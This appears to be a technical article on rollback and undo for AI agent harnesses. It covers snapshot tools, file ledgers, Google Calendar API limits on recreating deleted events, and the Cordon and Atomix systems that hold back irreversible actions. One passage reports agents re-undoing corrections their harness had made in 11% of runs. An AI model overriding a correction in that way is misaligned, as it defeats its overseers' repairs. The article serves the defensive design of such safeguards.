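Planarian can freeze the sandbox but not the remote service, so its guarantee depends on nobody else changing the part of the service that the agent can read or write. In a shop's live database, any customer purchase breaks this assumption. The example below shows what happens to two products, A and B, when the agent changes only A.

| Time | Event | A in the database | B in the database | Local report |
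|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Snapshot | 100 | 30 | A 100, B 30 |
| 10:05 | The agent changes A and the report | 50 | 30 | A 50, B 30 |
| 10:10 | The shop sells two of A and one of B | 48 | 29 | A 50, B 30 |
| 10:15 | Rollback | 100 | 29 | A 100, B 30 |

The rollback restores the before-image of A, which erases the sale of two units. It leaves B alone because the agent never changed it, so the report no longer matches the database. The remote half of a Planarian snapshot is only a position in the list of the agent's own requests, so it can't be used to restore a shared database to an earlier point in time.

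The before-images also depend on nothing else changing the row between the save and the write. At PostgreSQL's default isolation level, a sale can change the row between the transaction's first statement and its second, unless the transaction locks the row. Planarian's lock covers only requests that go through its proxy.

The 50 tasks replayed the requests of one agent, so they don't test what happens when other people change the same data. Assuming that nobody else will change it is reasonable for a test database created for the job, or for a calendar with one user. In a database with branches, such as Neon or Dolt, the agent could have its own branch. Conflicts with other people's changes would then come up when somebody merges the branch into the live data.

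### Restoring over later changes

Product A can recover its sale if the undo reverses the agent's change instead of restoring the old value. The agent reduced the quantity by 50, so the undo adds 50 to whatever is there now:

new value = current value + (before-image − after-image) = 48 + (100 − 50) = 98

This works for a sale because sales also add to or subtract from the quantity. The formula gives the wrong result when a change replaces the quantity instead. The table shows four things that could happen after the agent writes 50.

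| What happens next | Current value | Restore the 100 | Add back 50 | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The shop sells two units | 48 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| A colleague counts the shelf and enters 97 | 97 | 100 | 147 | 97 |
| A colleague notices the mistake and writes 100 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 100 |

Neither method is right in every row. A harness can't determine from a quantity of 48 alone whether it came from a sale or a count, so it would need a history of the changes to choose the right method.

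The harness can, however, recognise the first row, where a plain restore is safe. It saves the after-image of 50 along with the before-image, and restores the 100 only if the current value is still 50. Otherwise, it leaves the record alone and shows the user all three values. If the agent has changed the record several times, the harness has to compare the current value with the latest after-image. Planarian can't make this check because the after-images it stores contain keys but no quantities.

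The check has the same weakness as a before-image that the harness reads separately, because the data can change between the read and the write. If the harness reads 50, the shop sells two units, and the harness then writes 100, that write erases the sale from the stock count. In a database, a conditional write prevents this by setting the quantity to 100 only if it is still 50.

### Hermes Agent's ledger

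Hermes Agent makes a similar check for files. According to Nous Research, it records a hash of the file's content in a ledger each time one of its file tools writes successfully. When the user asks for a rollback, it compares each file with the ledger, restores the ones that still match, and lists the others as hand edits that it has kept. The "--all" option restores every file, whether or not it matches.

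Hermes Agent's checkpoints cover some shell commands as well as file-tool writes, but the ledger records only the file-tool writes. If the agent damages a file with "sed -i", the result doesn't match the ledger. By the documented rules, a default rollback would treat the damage as the user's own work and leave it in place.

| Last change to the file | Default rollback |
|---|---|
| The agent used a file tool | Restored |
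| The user edited it afterwards | Kept |
| The agent ran "sed -i" on it | Kept, including the damage |
| Any of these, but the ledger is empty | Restored, including over the user's edits |

The case in the last row can occur when the agent has worked on a project only through the shell. Hermes Agent then has no hashes to compare, so it falls back to a full restore that the user didn't request. Asking first would be safer. Users can at least preview the differences before any rollback, or restore a single file.

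Hermes Agent saves the current state before a rollback, so the user can undo the rollback. This also protects most edits that the ledger fails to recognise. But if the user's editor saves a file after that snapshot and just before Hermes Agent overwrites the file, there is no copy of the edit. Hermes Agent's lock doesn't prevent this, because it only keeps Hermes Agent's own processes from interfering with each other, and the editor doesn't use it.

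A harness could narrow this gap by moving the current file aside instead of overwriting it. Linux can swap the names of two files in one step, so the harness could prepare the old version as a second file, swap the two, and then hash the file it moved aside. If the hash doesn't match the after-image, the harness can swap them back. The user's edit survives either way, because the harness hasn't overwritten anything.

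### Undo in OpenCode and Claude Code

OpenCode's undo only affects files that changed during the agent's steps, but it doesn't check whether anyone has edited them since. The documentation warns that undo replaces the files' current contents with older versions. Undo won't run while the agent is working, but it can't protect against other programs or editors, so the documentation advises users to commit or back up important work first.

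OpenCode takes a snapshot before and after each step and attributes any change between them to the agent. If the user saves notes.md while the agent is working on something else, OpenCode counts that change as part of the step, and an undo will probably revert it.

The user can get such an edit back with "redo", which returns the files to how they were before the first undo. Redo is available only until the user sends the next prompt, and it overwrites any changes the user has made to those files since the undo.

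An undo in OpenCode can also leave files in states from different times, because it covers only steps that ended cleanly. For example, an agent might add a function to one file, then add a call to it in another file during a step that the user interrupts. The undo may then remove the function but leave the call.

A file's path can lead somewhere else by the time of an undo. Suppose Claude Code edits config/settings.json, and the user later replaces the config directory with a link to one that several projects share. Writing the old settings back to the same path would overwrite the shared file. According to Anthropic, a rewind skips files that are links, and it now also skips a file if its parent directory no longer leads to the same place as it did at the checkpoint.

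Skipping files leaves a partial undo, and a program that ignores the count of skipped files may present it as complete. Hermes Agent is stricter about repositories nested inside a project, because its checkpoints don't fully contain them. If the chosen checkpoint has one, it refuses a full rollback before changing anything. Refusing seems better when the files depend on each other, but when they are unrelated, restoring most of them is more useful than restoring none.

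### Merging the undo with later edits

Leaving a file alone because the user has edited it protects the edit but also keeps the agent's mistake. For text files, a merge can often separate them. Suppose a settings file has 60 lines. The agent changes the minimum stock on line 3 from 100 to 50, and the user then corrects a supplier's name on line 40. A merge compares three versions:

- From the after-image to the current file, only line 40 has changed. That is the user's edit, and the merge keeps it.
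- From the after-image to the before-image, only line 3 differs. That is the undo, and the merge applies it.

The result has a minimum stock of 100 and the correct supplier. Git's "revert" command undoes a commit in this way.

A merge needs the whole after-image, because a hash can show that a file has changed but not which lines changed. Keeping the after-image takes no extra space if the harness takes a snapshot after every step, since it already has that image as the starting point of the next step.

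If the user has also edited line 3, perhaps from 50 to 48, the merge can't determine what the line should be and reports a conflict. A text merge does no arithmetic, so it won't produce 98. Images and most office documents aren't made up of lines, so for them the choice is usually between one whole version and the other.

A merge can also succeed and leave the code broken. An agent might rename a function, and the user might later add a call to the new name elsewhere in the file. Because the changes are on different lines, undoing the rename causes no conflict, but the user's call then refers to a function that no longer exists. Running the project's tests after the undo will catch some of these cases.

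### Telling the agent

After files and records are restored to their old state, the agent's conversation may still describe the new one. Suppose the agent changes a value from 100 to 50 and the user rolls it back. The agent may rely on the conversation and base its next decision on 50. Or it may read the 100, conclude that its correction failed, and write 50 again.

Harnesses differ in whether they roll back the conversation when they restore files. OpenCode rolls back both together. Anthropic's developer documentation says that a file rewind leaves the conversation unchanged, so a developer who uses it has to tell the agent what happened. Hermes Agent removes only the latest turn of the conversation when it restores a whole project. If the user goes back five turns, the agent can still see the other four turns in the conversation, even though their changes are no longer in the files.

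Removing messages keeps the conversation accurate, but the agent also loses the record of what went wrong and may make the same mistake again. It may also repeat actions that the rollback didn't reverse. For example, if the harness restores the sandbox and the conversation to a point before the agent sent an order to a supplier, the agent will see an order that it still has to send. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a specification for saving and resuming workflows, describes how a system called Crab prevents this by giving the restored agent stored responses for the actions it had already completed.

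*Planarian* keeps the conversation and adds to it. After a rollback, it gives the harness a notice of the rollback, a description of the restored state, and an account of what happened when the agent continued from that state before. These accounts also help in choosing a snapshot, since the latest one is not always the right one to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a snapshot can be technically consistent and still contain a document that failed its checks or a plan based on outdated assumptions.

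Planarian tested this in three games, where a model could return to an earlier state after losing. Within 100 steps, it scored 15 times as high in Mario as a model without snapshots, and 1.4 times as high in Flappy Bird and Minecraft. A version that took snapshots but couldn't use them also beat the model without snapshots, so some of the gain didn't come from going back. This may be because the snapshots affected the games' timing. Every version that went back also had the added description, so the scores don't show how much the description contributed.

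Agents sometimes undo a repair they did not make. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) had agents continue from a point just after an error. In one control experiment, ten models each continued from 18 such points after the harness had corrected the state. The agent undid the correction at least once in 20 of the 180 runs (11%). The models were open-weight and some were small, so stronger models may do this less often.

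In the main experiment, the error was still in place and 12 models had to correct it themselves, with different amounts of help.

| What the agent received | Runs that corrected the error, of 1,437 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 (2%) |
| A notice that an earlier action was a mistake | 33 (2%) |
| The notice and the location of the mistake | 33 (2%) |
| A description of the error and guidance for repairing it | 151 (11%) |

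GPT-6.1-sol was an exception. In the telecom and banking tasks, it corrected 24% of errors without help, 29% with the notice, 37% with the location and 42% with guidance. Some of the errors could not be fixed, which lowers all of these rates. An agent whose environment has been rolled back has less to do than these agents, since the repair is already complete, but the results still suggest that a message like "your last change was rolled back" will often not be enough.

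A more useful notice would give the agent the current state and explain why its change was reversed. For example: "The user has reversed your change to product A. The quantity is now 98, which includes a sale of two units after your change. The figure of 50 came from a misread delivery note, so do not apply it again." The harness can fill in the quantities from its before-image, its after-image and the current record, but the reason has to come from the user or whatever check found the mistake.

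## What can be captured when a remote service shows too little of its state?

A harness can read the whole of a local file before saving it, but it has to read a record in a remote service through an API, the service's interface for other programs, which returns only part of the record. Suppose a hosted warehouse service returns a product's name and quantity, but not the password the service uses to order from the supplier. If an agent deletes the product, the harness can recreate it with the right name and quantity, but the next automatic order will fail because the password is missing.

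### What an API response leaves out

Many services hide passwords and access keys on purpose. GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for programmers, stores the secrets those jobs need. Its API returns a secret's name and dates but never its value, so if an agent overwrites a deployment key, the harness has no old key to write back. Terraform's write-only arguments leave a similar gap. Terraform passes their values, such as a database password, to the cloud service without storing them in the state file, so a copy of that file can't restore the password.

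In other cases, a program can read a value but can't set it again. According to Google's *Events*, an event's creator and creation time in Google Calendar are read-only. Programs also can't create the kind of event that comes from Gmail. They can read and cancel such an event, so a harness could save every field it can read and still be unable to recreate the event.

The contents of a response also depend on which account makes the request. In Google Calendar, only an event's creator can see its source, such as the email or web page it came from. If an agent deletes the event through a colleague's account, the before-image lacks the source. Since July 2026, Google has offered an access level that shows private events only as busy blocks. An agent with that access can't change private events, but a copy of the calendar made through its account would lack the details needed to restore them.

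Long lists may arrive incomplete. If a request limits the number of guests in the response, Google Calendar can leave some out and mark the response with the field "attendeesOmitted". A harness that doesn't check that field and writes the short list back could remove the missing people from the event, because a new guest list replaces the old one. Services also split long lists into pages. If an agent deletes a folder of 250 records and the service returns 100 at a time, a harness that saved only the first page has no copy of the other 150.

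A response can also be out of date or unfinished. Many services answer reads from copies of their data that lag slightly behind, so a read just after a sale may still return a stock count of 100 instead of 97. Google Calendar creates video meetings in the background and marks them "pending" until they are ready. A harness that saves the event while the meeting is still pending gets a before-image without the video link.

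If a service offers no version token, a modification time is a poor substitute. Google Calendar provides both ETags and a last-update time, but that time doesn't change when a user edits their reminders. A harness that compared only the times would treat an old copy of the reminders as current.

Even an exact copy of a record may not be enough to undo a change that spreads to other records. Suppose a meeting repeats every week for a year, all 52 instances are public, and an agent makes one private. Under a rule that Google introduced in July 2026, the whole series becomes private. The harness saved only that instance, so it writes "public" back to it, and Google Calendar ignores the request. Programs can make a series more visible only through its parent event, so all 52 meetings stay private until somebody makes the series public again.

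### Deleting a calendar event and creating it again

In April 2026, Google released a preview of a server that lets AI agents create, change and delete calendar events. Suppose a warehouse manager has organised a stocktaking meeting for 14 December, with four guests, a video link and an attached counting sheet. An agent using the manager's account deletes the event by mistake. The harness saved the API's response before the deletion and now uses it to recreate the event.

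| Part of the event | After the harness recreates it |
|---|---|
| Title, description, time and place | Restored |
| Guest list | Restored, if the response included everybody |
| Guests' answers | The harness can write them back, but Google recommends "needs action" for new events |
| Manager's reminders | Restored |
| Guests' own reminders | Probably lost, because the response contained only the manager's |
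| Private data that other programs attached to guests' copies | Probably lost, for the same reason |
| Counting sheet | Restored only if the request declares support for attachments |
| Label | Restored only if the request turns on the labels feature |
| Video link | New |
| Creation time | The time of the undo |

The harness could try to keep the old video link, but since February 2026 Google has advised against reusing meeting codes. Reuse can cause access problems and show meeting details to the wrong people. If the event gets a new link, guests who copied the old one into their notes may go to the wrong meeting.

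The harness also can't send the saved response back unchanged, because the response contains both of the event's identifiers, one for Google's API and one that other calendar systems recognise. A program should supply only one of them when it creates an event.

Reusing the API's identifier will probably fail too, because a deleted event stays in storage for a while and Google's *Handle API errors* lists an error for identifiers that already exist. Google recommends either generating a new identifier or updating the existing event. A new identifier breaks links from elsewhere. For example, a staff-planning program that stored the old identifier to look up the meeting's time will find a cancelled event.

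According to Google's *Create events*, if the harness chooses the new identifier instead of leaving that to the server, this prevents duplicates when a request succeeds but the program doesn't find out. If the connection drops during the undo, the harness can repeat the request without creating a duplicate event and sending a second set of invitations.

#### Emails about the change

A program that deletes an event can have Google Calendar notify all guests, only those who use other calendar systems, or nobody, according to Google's *Events* page on deletions. The same options exist for new events. If a program deletes and recreates an event with four guests, and notifies everybody both times, Google Calendar sends four cancellation emails and four invitations.

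Turning notifications off can also leave guests who use another calendar system with outdated information, because they may depend on the emails for updates. If the agent's deletion notified them and the harness then restores the meeting silently, they may still think it is cancelled. Google's *Events* page warns that some emails about new events might be sent whatever the setting.

Guests may have acted on the cancellation before the undo. One may have accepted another appointment for the same time, and if the manager had booked a meeting room, somebody else may have taken it. Restoring the event can't reverse any of this.

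#### Restoring the deleted event

Google Calendar keeps the details of deleted events on the organiser's calendar so that users can restore them, so recreating a deleted meeting is usually the wrong way to undo the deletion. The harness can still read the event under its old identifier, and programs can change an event's status. Changing it from "cancelled" to "confirmed" should therefore restore the original event with the same identifier, although the emails will already have gone out.

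The saved response remains useful as a fallback. Google warns that deleted events eventually disappear, and it doesn't give a period. Outside the organiser's calendar, a deleted event may retain nothing but its identifier. (Events that a guest has removed from their own calendar are an exception and keep their details.)

### Testing a capture

Documentation can't settle every question about an undo. For example, it is hard to tell from Google's reference pages whether guests' reminders return with a restored event. A developer can find out with a disposable record:

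1. Create a test record and give every field a value that differs from its default.
2. Read the record and save the response.
3. Make the change that the agent might make.
4. Restore the record with the harness's own undo code.
5. Wait for background work to finish, then read the record again.
6. Compare the two responses field by field.

The test event in the first step needs non-default values because a service often resets a lost field to its default. If the event starts without a label, it will have none after the undo either, so the comparison won't show whether the undo restores labels. The developer has to decide which differences to accept, since some are harmless, such as a new ETag or modification time. Each kind of action needs its own test because an undo that works after an edit may fail after a deletion. The guests should be test accounts too, or colleagues will receive the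 emails.

Two matching responses don't prove that the record is the same. Let *v* be the part of the record that the API shows and *h* the part it hides. The record starts as (*v*, *h*) and ends as (*v*′, *h*′). The test can establish that

*v*′ = *v*

but the hidden part appears in neither response, so *h*′ could be anything. In the warehouse service, a product that has lost its supplier password returns the same name and quantity as before.

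A developer can uncover some of the hidden state by testing the service. Placing a test order would show whether the password works, and signing in as one of the guests would show that guest's reminders. These tests miss any state that nobody thought to check.

Test results can also go out of date. An undo for a meeting's visibility might have passed in June 2026 and failed in July, when Google changed how visibility spreads through a series. Developers should repeat the tests regularly and whenever a service announces a change.

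### Responses to an incomplete before-image

Little published research covers undo. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27, about 6%, offered any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None reported how often recovery succeeded after data was corrupted, or what it cost.

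The 27 is an estimate. In a check on part of the collection, two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as offering rollback. The count also combines undoing changes to an agent's own memory, reversing half-finished workflows and reversing effects on the outside world. Ding and colleagues note that the last kind is rarer than the total suggests. They searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, so the search is unlikely to explain the low number. The count covers only research papers, not the products people use.

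Here is what a harness could do when an agent asks to delete the stocktaking meeting.

| Response | What happens to the meeting | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the call | It stays | The user has to delete it by hand if the agent was right |
| Ask a person | It stays until somebody approves | Waiting, and careless approvals if there are many requests |
| Hold the deletion back | It stays until the harness has checked the whole task | The agent has to work without the real result |
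| Use soft deletion | It disappears, but the user can restore it for a while | Guests may already have received cancellations |
| Delete it and keep a partial before-image | It disappears | If the harness has to recreate it, some data and links are lost |

Refusing irreversible calls, as *Planarian*'s proxy does, is safe only if the proxy classifies requests correctly. A simple rule might allow calendar deletions because the API can also create events, overlooking the cancellation emails that a deletion can send to attendees.

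Disabling something is often a good substitute for deleting it. An administrator who suspends a user's account can reactivate it later with its settings intact, while a new account would start without them. If the harness can't read a secret, the agent can save the new value under a new name and switch the jobs to it. The old secret stays in place, so undo only has to switch the jobs back. But an old access key remains valid until somebody cancels it, so anyone who has stolen it can keep using it.

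The delay an approval adds depends on how quickly the person responds. In experiments with *Cordon*, workflows with one approval each took 31.4 seconds on average, including about 12 seconds of waiting for the approval. A user who is away could take an hour.

### Holding effects back until the task is checked

Two systems from 2026, Cordon and Atomix, delay a message or an API call until they have checked the rest of the task. Cordon puts outgoing actions in an outbox and makes file changes in a temporary copy of the workspace. At the end of the task, it checks everything together, then either releases the actions and applies the file changes or discards both.

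Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads logs that contain an access key, summarises them, and uses the summary to prepare a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the message might leak the key. Cordon records which earlier results each new result depends on, so it can trace the message back to the logs before sending it.

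Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a system that treats actions differently according to whether it can undo them. Suppose an agent books a hotel, a car and a flight, and then emails a confirmation:

- Atomix makes the bookings immediately, because it can cancel them later.
- It holds the email and tells the agent that the message is in a queue.
- If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email. The user may still have to pay a cancellation fee.
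- If everything succeeds, it sends the email.

When several agents share a resource, Atomix also waits until no earlier work on it can still arrive. This prevents an agent from sending a confirmation based on a booking that another agent is about to change.

When the harness holds an action, the agent receives only a placeholder, which can block later steps. For example, if the agent requests a meeting, it can't put the video link in a document until the harness releases the request, because the link doesn't exist yet. Holding actions therefore works better for final steps, such as sending a confirmation, than for steps whose results the agent needs.

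Neither system can take back an action once it has gone out. If a task ends with an order to a supplier and an email to a customer, Atomix sends them one after the other, so the order may succeed and the email fail, leaving the task half finished. Atomix retries a limited number of times and then records what went out and what didn't. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software above the services can't prevent this, because the services would have to support a joint commit.

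#### How well it worked

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether tasks that should have been cancelled still sent messages. They ran 100 trials for each of five causes of cancellation, such as a failed tool or a timeout.

| Method | Unwanted messages sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undo completed steps afterwards | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and repeat | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
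| Atomix, with the email in the wrong category | 300 |

Atomix sent none of the unwanted messages, and all the methods delivered the 500 that should have gone out. Two other methods that hold messages back also sent no unwanted ones, but they needed about 50 and 30 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

The last row matters most for services with hidden effects. Atomix relies on a developer to categorize each tool correctly. A developer who reads only the list of API operations could easily class a calendar deletion as reversible, with "create event" as its undo. Atomix would then delete the meeting immediately, and the cancellation notices would go out before any check.

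Atomix had less of an advantage in recovering from failures. In a simulated shop where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, it completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks without leaving errors behind. Returning to a checkpoint and repeating the steps did about as well, completing 16, and the six other methods completed at most two. The main reason to choose Atomix over checkpoints is therefore to prevent unwanted messages.

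Cordon's researchers built 45 workflows that each contained a risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. An agent without protection carried out the harmful action in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped it in 14, noticed it too late in five and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped it in all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the result shows that the checks work on those risks, but is little evidence of how Cordon handles others.

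Cordon could have achieved the same score by blocking nearly everything, so its results on harmless tasks matter too. It completed 90% of the tasks in a customer-service benchmark, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected agent, a difference the researchers attributed to ordinary variation between runs. Both completed all the tasks in a benchmark of terminal work.

A separate test of rollback used five scripted mistakes in local files, each repeated three times. Cordon took a median of 4 milliseconds to roll back, and the task could continue in all 15 trials. Git's "restore" command left a median of 73 differences, and the task couldn't continue in any trial. Resetting with Git and deleting the untracked files worked in 12 trials but didn't repair a changed file permission. These tests don't cover remote records. If a remote action has already been sent, Cordon keeps information for an audit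 or a compensating action but doesn't promise to reverse it.

### Keeping a partial before-image

A partial before-image is still worth saving if the harness also records what is missing. For the stocktaking meeting, the record could look like this:

```
Action:             delete "Stocktaking", 14 December
Saved:              title, time, place, 4 guests and their answers,
                    manager's reminders, link to the counting sheet
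Not visible:        guests' reminders and private data
Can't be set again: creation time
New if recreated:   identifier, video link
Can't be reversed:  emails to 4 guests
```

If the harness shows this list before the deletion, the user can decide whether the losses matter. For a meeting with no guests, most of the entries don't apply, so there is little reason to interrupt the user. After an undo, the same list shows the user what to fix by hand, for example by sending the guests a new video link.

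The list must also distinguish an empty field from a hidden one. If the response contains no source, the event may never have had one, or the account may lack permission to see it. The harness can resolve this by checking whether the account created the event. When it can't tell, it should record "unknown", because recording "empty" would lead the user to think nothing was lost.

The main drawback of this approach is that somebody has to write these lists for each service and keep them up to date. A restore test can produce much of a list automatically, since every field that differs after the undo belongs on it. The hidden fields have to come from the documentation or from checks with other accounts.

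Gaps in the saved state matter less if the harness restores only what the agent changed. Suppose the agent renamed the meeting and the harness has the old title but no copy of the label. Google Calendar's "update" request replaces the whole event, so sending back the partial saved copy would restore the title but could remove the label. Its "patch" request changes only the fields it contains, so a patch with the old title leaves the label unchanged. Each patch counts as three units against Google's usage quota, so restoring 200 titles would use 600 units.
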